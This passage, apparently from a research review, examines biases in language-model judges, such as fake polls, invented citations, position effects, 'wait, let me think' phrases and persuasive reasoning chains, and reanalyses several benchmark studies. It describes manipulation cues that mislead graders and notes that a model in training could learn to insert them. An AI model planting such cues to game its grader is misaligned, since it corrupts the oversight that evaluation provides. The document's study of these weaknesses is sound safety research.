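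The rewards are based on comparing repeated attempts at the same prompt, not verdicts before and after a swap, so it is a little surprising that this worked. Liang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches shallow shortcuts on hard pairs, and that their labels are better suited to learning. A simpler possibility is that many reversals come from inconsistency between attempts, and that a judge trained to give the same verdict eight times in a row is less likely to reverse it when the answers swap places. This would not remove a consistent preference for one position. If most of the eight traces favour the first answer because it comes first, the method labels that answer as better and rewards those traces.

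### JudgeBiasBench

These experiments all concern position bias. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) covers 12 biases in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. Seven concern the style of an answer: length, authority, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and concrete detail. Two concern a statement of the writer's gender or race. The other three are bandwagon bias, position bias and superficial reflection bias. In the last of these, the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" appears between the answers and makes the second look like a considered correction.

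The researchers began with pairs that people had already compared. For the style biases, a model rewrote the worse answer to add the feature and the better answer to remove it. A second model discarded rewrites that had changed which answer was better. Two people then checked 100 of the remaining pairs and agreed that the better answer was still better in 97. The score counts only verdicts that were right to begin with:

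bias sensitivity rate = right verdicts that become wrong once the cue is added ÷ all verdicts that were right without it

This avoids blaming bias for questions that the judge could never answer. A lower rate is better.

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 judges that write out a judgement and seven conventional reward models that only output a number. They name Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as judges with advanced reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini always reason first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B can each run with thinking on or off, and their list of judges doesn't include the setting used. The table's nine-bias column weights biases in the same way as the overall score but leaves out bandwagon, position and superficial reflection, which don't apply to a model that scores one answer at a time.

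| Judge | Reasons first | Length | Bandwagon | Position | Nine biases | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Optional | 11.2% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 8.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Always | 22.5% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | Always | 30.5% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 14.1% | 12.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | If prompted | 13.0% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Optional | 41.2% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 20.8% | 22.2% |
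| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | If prompted | 36.2% | 31.0% | 30.0% | 24.6% | 26.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Never | 15.5% | n/a | n/a | 11.4% | n/a |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps to reduce bias. Their three reasoning judges have the lowest overall bias rates among the judges that generate text, but most of the others are much smaller or older models. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large chat model without built-in thinking, is only a tenth of a point behind o4-mini overall. On the nine biases in the answers themselves, Kimi and the Skywork reward model, which generates no text, both do better than o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning judges are clearly ahead of Kimi on position bias and somewhat ahead on bandwagon bias, but on length bias o4-mini does more than twice as badly as Kimi.

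Judges trained specifically for grading did worst. The four in the benchmark, all from before the recent wave of reinforcement learning, had overall rates between 23.9% and 42.4%. The benchmark did not include JudgeLRM, Reward Reasoning Model, RM-R1 or J1.

Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise. Every cue was meant to favour the worse answer, but when the cues were added, 291 of Claude's wrong verdicts became right, while 384 right ones became wrong. Claude's accuracy over all 4,504 items therefore fell by only about 2 points. Accuracy also fell by about 2 points for Kimi, nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

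The position test also largely misses bias toward the second answer. It shows the better answer first and then moves it to second place, so a judge that leans toward the second answer will rarely switch from a correct verdict to a wrong one, and it will score well. JudgeLRM, whose lean had moved to the second answer, would probably look better on this test than on a signed measure.

### Training on biased examples

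To reduce these biases, Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of answers designed to trigger them. For style and identity biases, GPT-4o wrote new wrong answers with subtle errors and a prominent misleading feature, such as an authoritative citation. For the other biases, the researchers changed the order of the answers or the surrounding text. The judge first learned to imitate a small number of GPT-4o's reasoning traces, then trained with GRPO, earning 1 point for the right verdict and losing half a point for bad formatting. The reward has no term for bias, so the judge learns to resist it only through the examples.

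They also ran the same procedure without the biased examples, and trained conventional reward models from the same starting model. Together these runs separate the effect of learning to reason about ordinary pairs from the effect of practising on the biases:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
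| Imitating traces only | 26.4% | 72.8% | 60.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO on ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with biased pairs added | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model, ordinary pairs | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
| Reward model, biased pairs added | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

Training the judge to reason about ordinary pairs lowered its bias sensitivity by 6.2 points. Adding the biased pairs lowered it by another 9.9. The first gain is worth having, since nothing in that training aimed at a particular bias, though it may owe something to the extra practice at grading as well as to the reasoning. The second doesn't depend on reasoning first. The conventional reward model, which writes nothing, improved by 18.2 points when it got biased examples. (Its figures cover only the nine biases that apply to it, so its final 12.2% isn't strictly comparable with the judge's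 10.8%.)

Reasoning may add a little to the effect of the biased examples. A judge that first learned to imitate bare verdicts ended at 14.3% after reinforcement learning. Judges that first imitated reasoning traces, then went through the same reinforcement learning, ended at 10.8% with traces from GPT-4o, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. These differences are small for single training runs. The rate also rose and fell with the amount of biased data, from 10.8% with one biased pair for every four ordinary ones to 15.1% with two and 11.1% with three. Given that variation, a gap of three or four points between two sets of traces might be chance.

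Training on the biased examples made the judge slightly worse on four general benchmarks. Scored in both orders, it did between 0.7 and 3.7 points worse than the version trained only on ordinary pairs. Increasing the share of biased pairs lowered its performance further. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, its score on RMB, one of the four benchmarks, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

The accuracy columns also suggest that the judge and the reward model may have learned to treat a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer, instead of learning to ignore it. A judge that ignored such cues would be about equally accurate with and without them. After training on biased pairs, the judge scored 72.1% without the cues and 77.4% with them, and the reward model shows the same pattern. In the examples that GPT-4o wrote, the misleading feature always came with a wrong answer. The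 cues in the test always favour the worse answer too, so a model that penalised them would get an excellent score on JudgeBiasBench but would also mark down a good answer for citing its source.

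## The case that reasoning judges keep the old biases

Some researchers accept that general reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 judge more accurately than ordinary ones, but argue that the same cues still bias them. When two answers to an everyday question are both sound, a judge's skill at checking them helps little. A remark about what most people prefer, or a more detailed style, can then affect the verdict much as it would with a judge that doesn't reason.

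Most of the evidence comes from two comparisons. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that reasoning models are no better than ordinary ones at resisting a fake opinion poll. *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning models are better judges overall but still overrate answers with superficial qualities such as length. The numbers in the two papers support this narrower claim better.

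### Five judges and eight datasets

Wang and colleagues tested two reasoning models as judges, each alongside a non-reasoning counterpart. R1's counterpart is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model. R1-70b's counterpart is Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs to make R1-70b. The third non-reasoning judge, GPT-4o, had no reasoning counterpart.

Four of the datasets contain pairs of answers with a recorded preference, and the judge must pick the preferred one. Emerton covers varied tasks, Orca has tutor-like answers to academic questions, Py has computer programs, and Truthy has answers that differ in factual accuracy. The other four datasets cover mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, and come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with ten options. The judge picks one of the options, which is closer to answering a question than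 to evaluating someone else's answer.

The researchers measured consistency, along with accuracy before and after adding a cue, and averaged the results over three runs. Their sample prompt asks for a single letter, so the ordinary judges presumably wrote nothing before the verdict, while the reasoning models still produced a trace.

Each dataset has only 100 items, and the results are noisy. With no cue added, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Emerton is 70% in the bandwagon test and 54% in the authority test, and R1-70b's accuracy on mathematics is 37% in one test and 57% in the other. A gap of five or ten points between two judges on one dataset therefore means little, and patterns that recur across datasets deserve more weight.

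### A fake poll

Wang and colleagues tested for bandwagon bias by adding a statement that 90% of people believed the worse answer was better. The table shows the effect on the preference datasets.

| Judge | Reasons first | Accuracy on Emerton, without and with the poll | Average fall, four datasets | Verdicts unchanged, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 73% → 37% | 20.5 points | 76.5% |
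| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70% → 25% | 32.5 points | 66.5% |
| R1-70b | Yes | 73% → 29% | 27.8 points | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 75% → 19% | 36.5 points | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | No | 76% → 65% | 7.3 points | 89.8% |

A coin toss would score 50% on these pairs, so a fall to 37% is severe. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning brings no gain in robustness. The group averages roughly support that, since the two reasoning judges lost 24 points and the three ordinary ones lost 25. But GPT-4o greatly lowers the ordinary judges' average loss, and nobody knows how a reasoning version of it would have done. The reasoning judges did better than their ordinary counterparts. R1 kept more of its verdicts than V3 on all four datasets, and R1-70b kept more than Llama on three, with slightly fewer on Truthy (78% against 81%).

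The same figures show how many correct verdicts the poll overturned. On Emerton, R1 changed 38% of its verdicts and lost 36 points of accuracy. With only two options, every change is either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so about 37 verdicts in 100 became wrong and one became right. The poll therefore overturned roughly half of R1's 73 correct verdicts. The same calculation gives 64% for V3, 67% for R1-70b, 81% for Llama and 20% for GPT-4o.

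The reasoning models held up somewhat better than their non-reasoning counterparts, but a judge that abandons half its correct verdicts because of one sentence is hardly robust. GPT-4o's result also suggests that a judge can resist being swayed by a poll without a reasoning trace.

The damage was smaller where the answers offered more to check. Averaged over the five judges, accuracy fell by 38 points on Emerton and 26 on Orca, but by 19 on programs and 17 on factual accuracy. On the exam questions the poll barely affected average accuracy at all, with a fall of 4 points in mathematics and no change in chemistry. (The results for history and psychology are less reliable. R1 has identical figures for the two subjects, and so does R1-70b, which looks like a copying error.)

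Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have the advantage on factual questions. This was true of R1, which kept 82% of its choices in both mathematics and chemistry, against 76% and 74% for V3. It was not true of R1-70b, which kept 48% and 47% against Llama's 64% and 55%. R1's accuracy in mathematics also fell by 10 points to 82%, the largest drop of any judge, though it remained far more accurate than the others. Much of R1's advantage on factual questions comes from being able to answer more of them correctly.

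Polls may also have more effect on preference tasks because the correct answer there is the one that people preferred. A genuine poll would therefore be excellent evidence, perhaps better than the judge's own reading, and the prompt doesn't indicate that the poll is fake. In mathematics a popular answer is weaker evidence, because a capable judge can work out the right one. A judge that weighed evidence sensibly would follow polls more on preference tasks, whether it reasoned or not. Developers still have good reason to want the judge to ignore such remarks, since a model in training could learn to put them in its answers.

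One of R1's traces shows this kind of weighing. Two answers gave the same fact about a character called Corelli, and the poll showed 90% support for the worse one. R1 first wrote that the facts were identical and that it would compare completeness. It then wrote that the 90% figure suggested it was missing something, added that the popular answer gave more context, and chose that answer. This counts against the case for reasoning, but the researchers selected this single trace as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

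### A fake authority

Authority bias showed almost the opposite pattern. On the preference datasets, Wang and colleagues attached an invented citation to the worse answer, which hardly lowered any judge's accuracy. Average accuracy rose by 8 points on Emerton and by 2 on Orca, and fell by 1 on each of the other preference datasets. R1's accuracy rose by 13 points on Emerton.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an expert citation may prompt a judge to check the answer more thoroughly. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o, which gained the most, 14 points, without reasoning first. GPT-4o's starting accuracy on Emerton was unusually low in this test, at 66% compared with 76% to 80% in the other three, so its gain may be little more than a return to normal. R1's starting accuracy was typical, so its gain needs another explanation, perhaps that a book reference looks odd when added to a short conversational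 answer.

The reasoning judges' verdicts were also less stable here. R1-70b kept 73% to 87% of its verdicts across the four datasets, while Llama kept 90% to 97%. Accuracy didn't fall, so the changed verdicts probably don't reflect deference to the citation. All the judges sampled their words at random, and a long trace gives that randomness more chances to change the verdict.

On the exam questions authority did real damage. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points.

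| Judge | Mathematics | Chemistry | History | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −3 | −13 | −17 | −12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −27 | −31 | −18 | −12 |
| R1-70b | −19 | −2 | −32 | −26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −12 | −20 | −17 | −6 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −15 | +1 | −2 |

The researchers attribute this to judges trusting experts more when the content is technical and difficult. But the cue seems to have changed along with the task. In their preference example, a citation follows the answer. In their exam example, the cue is much stronger because a Harvard professor states that a particular option is correct. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the stronger cue.

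Comparing R1 with V3 is more informative, since both received the same cue. R1 lost far less accuracy than V3 in mathematics and chemistry, but almost exactly as much in history and psychology. All four subjects are factual, so whether a question is factual may not determine whether reasoning helps. Reasoning lets a model redo a calculation, but not look up what happened to Russian serfs after 1861. On a question about that topic, R1's trace included evidence against the professor's answer and expressed hesitation about contradicting him, and R1 finally chose his answer without much confidence.

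R1-70b doesn't fit well with the idea that reasoning protects a judge only where it can derive the answer. It lost more than Llama in three of the four subjects, including mathematics. The idea is plausible and agrees with the Qwen3 results on programming and mathematics, but only one pair of models supports it in this experiment.

### Position and distraction

To measure position bias, Wang and colleagues placed the better answer first and then second, and took the difference in a judge's accuracy as its position preference. Averaged over the four preference datasets, V3 leaned toward the second answer by 34.5 points and R1 by 11. On Emerton alone, V3 leaned toward it by 54 points and R1 by 25. R1-70b leaned toward the second answer by 5 points on average, and GPT-4o toward the first by about 4.

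The researchers emphasise that reasoning models favour the later answer, which they connect with the models' susceptibility to phrases that imitate deliberation. Their results also show that R1's position bias was about a third the size of V3's. On chemistry questions, it almost vanished. V3 was right 57% of the time when the correct option came first of ten and 37% when it came last, while R1 was right 92% and 91% of the time.

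The distraction test inserted a sentence such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". When the sentence was about the better answer, accuracy on Emerton fell by 30 points for V3, 24 for GPT-4o, 20 for Llama, 12 for R1 and 4 for R1-70b. Wang and colleagues give R1's fall as 18% in their text, but their table shows a fall from 68% to 56%. The 18% may be either the relative fall, which is about 18%, or the average fall for all five judges, which was 18 points.

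Those figures, on which R1 looks more robust than Llama, cover only half of the test. When the irrelevant sentence was about the worse answer, R1's accuracy rose to 82% and Llama's to 87%. Moving the sentence from one answer to the other therefore changed R1's accuracy by 26 points and Llama's by 27, but R1-70b's by only 3. On the exam questions, the sentence never changed R1's accuracy by more than 4 points.

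On preference data, these reasoning judges usually handled the four biases better than their non-reasoning counterparts did, except for authority bias, but they were still quite susceptible to bias.

### Huang and colleagues' matched pairs

Huang and colleagues used four pairs of models, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one. One pair was again R1 and V3. The others came from the Qwen family: QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the Thinking and Instruct variants of both Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's score first and the reasoning model's second.

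| Pair | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Follows the criterion | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 89.7 → 91.2 | 84.2 → 80.5 | 87.8 → 95.2 | 76.5 → 79.0 | 81.3 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 89.3 → 91.1 | 60.4 → 79.8 | 83.2 → 91.1 | 67.7 → 79.3 | 82.5 → 67.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 89.9 → 92.0 | 74.0 → 83.9 | 95.7 → 97.4 | 59.3 → 83.1 | 81.3 → 77.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 89.0 → 92.9 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 82.5 → 91.2 | 64.6 → 77.6 | 80.0 → 75.0 |

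The first two benchmarks measure general accuracy, and the reasoning models won seven of the eight comparisons. The gains were largest in programming and mathematics. The exception was R1 on JudgeBench, where it did badly on knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to R1's training, which they say makes it more likely to invent facts. That tendency would also help explain why R1 deferred to a professor on history as readily as V3 did.

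Huang and colleagues built the test behind the "follows the criterion" column from pairs in which one answer is better overall and the other is better on a single criterion. In one pair, written for a request for an advertising headline for a house in Seattle, a short headline is rated higher overall and a longer reply is rated higher for helpfulness. A judge that follows its instructions should choose the headline when asked for an overall verdict and switch to the longer reply when asked only about helpfulness. The score is how often the judge switches, counting only cases where it got the overall verdict right. All four reasoning models switched more often than their siblings, and Huang and colleagues report that the reasoning models kept restating and checking the instructions in their traces.

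They also tested attacks in which an answer contains text meant to manipulate the judge, such as a fabricated line of reasoning. On an index where lower means safer, the average went from −0.10 for V3 to −0.18 for R1, from 0.05 to −0.24 for Qwen3-30B, and from 0.03 to −0.19 for Qwen3-Next. QwQ did slightly worse than its counterpart, at −0.09 against −0.14. Despite its better average, R1 did much worse than V3 on one attack, scoring 0.88 against 0.35.

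The last two columns of the table both concern bias, but their results conflict. In LLMBar, the worse answer clearly fails to follow the instruction, and reasoning judges were much better at rejecting it. BiasBench tests whether a judge favors superficial qualities, and there all four reasoning judges did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts. Huang and colleagues think this is because a reasoning judge often works through a list of criteria, so an answer can score well by being long or concrete even when it isn't the better one. For example, a padded answer might get separate credit for depth, specificity and completeness.

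This would explain why a judge can be better at following instructions and worse at resisting padding. If the prompt doesn't say which criteria matter most, a judge that follows instructions closely may list many criteria and weight them similarly. When the researchers had judges write an evaluation plan that separated primary from secondary criteria, most of the deficit disappeared.

The BiasBench evidence for a serious loss comes from the two older reasoning models, R1 and QwQ. The unrounded scores are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests the test had 80 items. If so, R1 and QwQ got 13 and 12 more items wrong than their siblings, a difference that is hard to dismiss as chance. The newer Thinking models got only three and four more wrong, which chance could easily produce.

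It also fits poorly with Jayarao and colleagues' finding that thinking made Qwen3-4B less sensitive to padding. They used the same weights with and without thinking, so some of the loss on BiasBench may come from differences in training rather than from the reasoning trace. But R1's poor score for length bias in JudgeBiasBench agrees with Huang and colleagues' account.

Length bias also varies widely between model families. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured it using answers padded with filler, on a scale where zero means no preference. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured the longer answer, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude −0.12. All of them usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. Huang and colleagues' pairs come only from DeepSeek and Qwen, and reasoning might affect other families differently.

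### Searching for biases nobody has listed

Both comparisons test biases that researchers already knew about. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for others automatically. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to add a known bias, and the judge picks an answer and explains its choice. When the judge is wrong, it has to explain its mistake further, and the teacher looks for new biases in that explanation. The teacher then adds each candidate bias to a separate set of wrong answers. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the list of known biases and the search continues.

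The biases the search found include preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source text word for word. It found 48 effective biases in the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 14 in Qwen3-8B. But Qwen3-8B ran with thinking off, so these results describe ordinary judges rather than reasoning judges.

They do help with the question of facts and preferences. JudgeBench has an objectively correct answer for every pair, and the biases still raised error rates by an average of 6.9 points across seven judges. The rise was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points. A checkable answer evidently doesn't protect a judge that fails to check it. (Mathematics also had the lowest error rates to begin with. On the other subjects some judges were already close to guessing, so they had less accuracy to lose.)

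Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, and tested five larger models on it. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original benchmark to 74.7% on the new one, and DeepSeek-V3's from 37.4% to 67.5%. Doubao Seed 1.6, a ByteDance model that can think before answering, did best by a wide margin, going from 11.9% to 20.4%. Lai and colleagues don't specify in their results whether thinking was on, so we can't tell whether reasoning explains its lead. Its error rate also changed inconsistently on subjects with checkable answers, falling from 5.3% to 2.0% on logic problems but rising from 6.8% to 21.9% in mathematics.

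The error rates on JudgeBench-Pro are weak evidence of how often judges err in everyday grading. The researchers generated 6,200 biased pairs, kept only those that Qwen3-32B got wrong in both orders, and removed more after checking by hand, leaving 1,178. Any model with weaknesses similar to Qwen3-32B's will do badly on items chosen this way.

### Which models the tests cover

The reasoning judges in these comparisons are fairly old. R1 and R1-70b came out in January 2025, QwQ-32B in March, and the newest, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, in September. In Huang and colleagues' results, the two newer Qwen models lost much less on BiasBench than R1 and QwQ did, so the older figures may overstate the problem in current models.

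Norman and colleagues tested judges released as late as March 2026, but they suppressed the built-in reasoning of all seven models that have it, partly to keep the judges comparable and partly because long traces cut off the verdicts. Their position scores for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 convert to signed preferences of about 17 and 19 points, but these aren't evidence that newer judges are still biased when they use their built-in reasoning. Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning suppressed in the same way, had a preference of less than one point.

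## The case that reasoning adds new biases

Fake polls and padded answers influence judges whether or not they reason. Some researchers argue that reasoning models also have their own weakness of giving credit to text that looks like reasoning, even when it is unsound or empty.

The argument is that reasoning models pick up new biases from their training, which rewards reasoning traces that end in right answers. In those traces, a phrase such as "wait, let me think" often comes just before the model corrects a mistake, so what follows tends to be better than what came before. A judge that has learned this pattern may also treat the text after such a phrase in a grading prompt as better, even though someone else wrote it. If the prompt contains reasoning in favour of one answer, the judge may also continue that reasoning as if it were its own instead of checking it.

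This view makes two claims that need separate evidence: that judges defer to text that resembles reasoning, and that judges that reason before scoring defer to it more than judges that don't. If both defer equally, the bias is real but reasoning hasn't added it.

### "Wait, wait, wait"

Wang and colleagues coined the term "superficial reflection bias" after noticing that R1 and R1-70b tended to prefer the second of two answers on preference data. They suspected that these models treated the prompt as a single train of thought, with the first answer as an early step and the second as the conclusion. To test this, they put the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers and measured position bias again. If they were right, adding the phrase should lower accuracy when the better answer comes first and raise it when the better answer comes second.

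Wang and colleagues report that the phrase shifted R1's and R1-70b's verdicts toward the later answer. But DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same family, showed a similar pattern. They think the likely cause is training data the DeepSeek models share. A model could learn this bias from training on many texts in which second thoughts improve on first ones, without generating a reasoning trace.

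V3's result makes it hard to attribute the bias to reasoning. Even without the phrase, V3 favored the second answer more than R1 did, so that preference doesn't depend on reasoning either. The phrase might still affect R1 through its reasoning trace and V3 in some other way, but the experiment can't show this. The experiment also didn't test a neutral sentence in the same place, so some of the shift may come from interrupting the prompt rather than from the phrase's wording.

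### Six kinds of fake reasoning

A larger follow-up by the same first author, *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), uses the name "fake reasoning bias". The researchers tested ten reasoning models and seven ordinary ones, including versions of GPT-5, on a benchmark they call THEATER. They used the same eight datasets as the earlier study, with 100 items each, but cut the exam questions from ten options to two.

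Three of the cues are short phrases placed between the two answers: "wait", "let me think" and a phrase announcing a second thought. The wrong answer always came second, so a judge swayed by the phrase would be less accurate. The other three cues come after both answers and support the wrong one: a single sentence claiming that most experts agree, a short chain of faulty steps, and a passage in which the writer pretends to change their mind.

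The researchers conclude that fake reasoning misleads both kinds of model and that reasoning models are less robust. For the short phrases, their consistency figures support this, but their accuracy figures don't.

| Effect of the three short phrases | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts unchanged, preference data | 80% | 75% |
| Verdicts unchanged, exam questions | 88% | 84% |
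| Fall in accuracy, preference data | 7.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Fall in accuracy, exam questions | 3.5 points | 2.6 points |

(The falls come from the accuracies that the researchers list for each phrase. The average falls they print are somewhat larger, but those are also smaller for reasoning models.)

Reasoning models changed more of their verdicts than other models did, but their accuracy fell less. If the phrases had biased them more strongly toward the wrong answer, their accuracy should have fallen more. A simpler explanation is random variation between runs, which can't be ruled out because the researchers don't report rerunning the unchanged prompts.

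A pilot test on history questions shows how large that noise could be. After the researchers inserted "let me think", the smallest reasoning model, R1-7B, changed 38 of its 100 verdicts. Its accuracy fell only from 53% to 48%, because about 21 or 22 right verdicts became wrong and 16 or 17 wrong ones became right. A judge that starts at 53% is close to guessing and would probably change many verdicts on a second attempt even without the phrase. Accuracy rose slightly for the two full-sized DeepSeek models, from 77% to 81% for R1 and from 82% to 85% for V3. OpenAI's o1-mini fits the theory better, as its accuracy fell by 10 points.

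The group averages also mix models of very different sizes. Comparing reasoning models with their closest non-reasoning relatives gives a different impression. The figures below show accuracy with a short phrase present, averaged over the three phrases, on the two datasets with separate results for each model.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Truthy | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 34% → 67% | 62% → 79% |
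| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 47% → 74% | 53% → 88% |
| GPT-5 chat → GPT-5 | 74% → 77% | 78% → 89% |

The reasoning model was more accurate in all six comparisons. These comparisons show each model's accuracy, not how far it fell, so much of the gap may reflect general ability. But in the earlier position test, when the better answer came first and no phrase followed it, V3 scored 59% on Truthy and R1 scored 73%. Across the two studies, the phrases seem to have lowered V3's score by about 25 points and R1's by about 6. That estimate is rough because the two scores for each model come from separate runs of 100 items. Some of the figures in THEATER are also inconsistent. For example, the reasoning models' average on Truthy with the "wait" phrase is 57% in one table and 67% in another.

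Of the longer cues, the one with the least reasoning did the most damage. On Truthy, the reasoning models scored 44% when a sentence claimed that experts preferred the wrong answer, 53% with the pretended change of mind and 60% with the chain of faulty steps. If these models favored text because it looked like reasoning, the chain should have done more harm than the appeal to experts, which exploits ordinary authority bias. Ordinary models scored 49%, 56% and 60%, so the reasoning models did slightly worse or the same on Truthy. On chemistry, the reasoning models did clearly better, scoring 55% to 59% against 39% to 43%.

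Wang, Tang and colleagues also read the traces of R1 and QwQ-32B. They argue that the short phrases make the judge more confident and that the judge absorbs the longer passages into its own reasoning. The traces they print do repeat injected claims, such as the one about experts. The examples for short phrases are less convincing. In two of the three, the judge reaches the right answer with or without the phrase. In the third, the phrase moves the verdict to the first answer, the opposite of what superficial reflection bias predicts.

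Another result is only weak evidence that reflection itself makes things worse. When the prompt told reasoning models to reflect on whether they were being superficial, their average accuracy on Truthy with the "second thought" phrase fell from 69% to 61%, but the whole drop came from o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The average of the other nine models didn't change.

### Judges shown the candidate's reasoning

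A stock phrase is an artificial cue, but judges often see real reasoning, because many models now write out a chain of thought before answering and developers may pass it to the judge. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested how this reasoning affects judgments. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). One model answered each question, and a judge then indicated whether it was certain that the answer was correct. Each judge was given the answer alone in one condition and the answer with its reasoning in the other.

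The researchers classed DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong judges and seven smaller open models as weak ones. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B answered 23% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 46%. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, first without the reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Wrong answers from Qwen3-8B | Wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
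|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (weak) | 77% → 92% | 34% → 98% |
| Qwen3-8B (weak) | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o (strong) | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (strong) | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (strong) | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the weak judges accepted more wrong answers, while two of the strong ones caught many more errors. But the strong judges also rejected more correct answers. Claude rejected about 9% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers without the reasoning and 44% with it. Seeing a weak model's reasoning seems to have made Claude more likely to reject answers in general, as well as better at finding mistakes.

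When shown DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning chains, every judge in the table accepted far more wrong answers, and the strong judges lost most of their advantage. Tu and colleagues suggest that these chains looked plausible and well organised even when they led to a wrong answer. A judge that can't determine the answer itself has some reason to rely on a capable model's chain, but that doesn't come close to justifying accepting about 90% of answers when fewer than half are right.

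Results on easy questions can hide that a judge accepts more wrong answers when it sees the reasoning, because few of the answers are wrong. On GSM8K, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. When the same model judged them, showing it the reasoning raised its agreement with the answer key from 75% to 95%. But with the reasoning it accepted 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without it. On a set of 140 MATH500 answers, half of them wrong, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted 1 without the reasoning and 6 with it.

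### Fluency, facts and sheer length

Tu and colleagues edited chains written by Qwen3-8B to find out which features of a chain persuade a judge. They disrupted fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit. They then made those statements false, for instance changing the orbit to 100 days, to disrupt factual accuracy as well. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted. Of these answers, 45% were correct.

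| Judge | No chain | Original chain | True statements at the start | False statements at the start | True statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 97% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 91% | 61% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 49% | 18% | 23% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 24% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

For Qwen3-8B, the interruption eliminated the effect of showing the chain, and making the statements false lowered acceptance by another 13 points. False statements had a less consistent added effect on other judges, and GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers with this set of false statements than with the true ones. The researchers' "all wrong" text leaves the last of the four statements true, which may explain part of this. The same true statements lowered acceptance less at the end of a chain than at the start.

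Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factual accuracy influence judges. The edits also show that judges graded the reasoning chain when they were asked to grade the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected nearly every correct trivia answer when the chain contained a statement about the Earth's orbit, which was irrelevant to whether the answer was right. The instructions told judges to declare themselves certain only if they were sure, and odd text might reasonably make them less sure, but not enough to justify rejecting nearly every correct answer.

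Reasoning chains may persuade partly because they are long. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had one model try to talk another out of a correct answer. The second model switched to the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when it saw only the argument, and 65.8% when it also saw the first model's reasoning trace. Meaningless filler of the same length worked almost as well as the trace (62.3%), as did random tokens (61.6%), and repeating the conclusion over and over worked better (70.9%). The models were debating rather than grading, but the results suggest that some deference to reasoning is a form of length bias.

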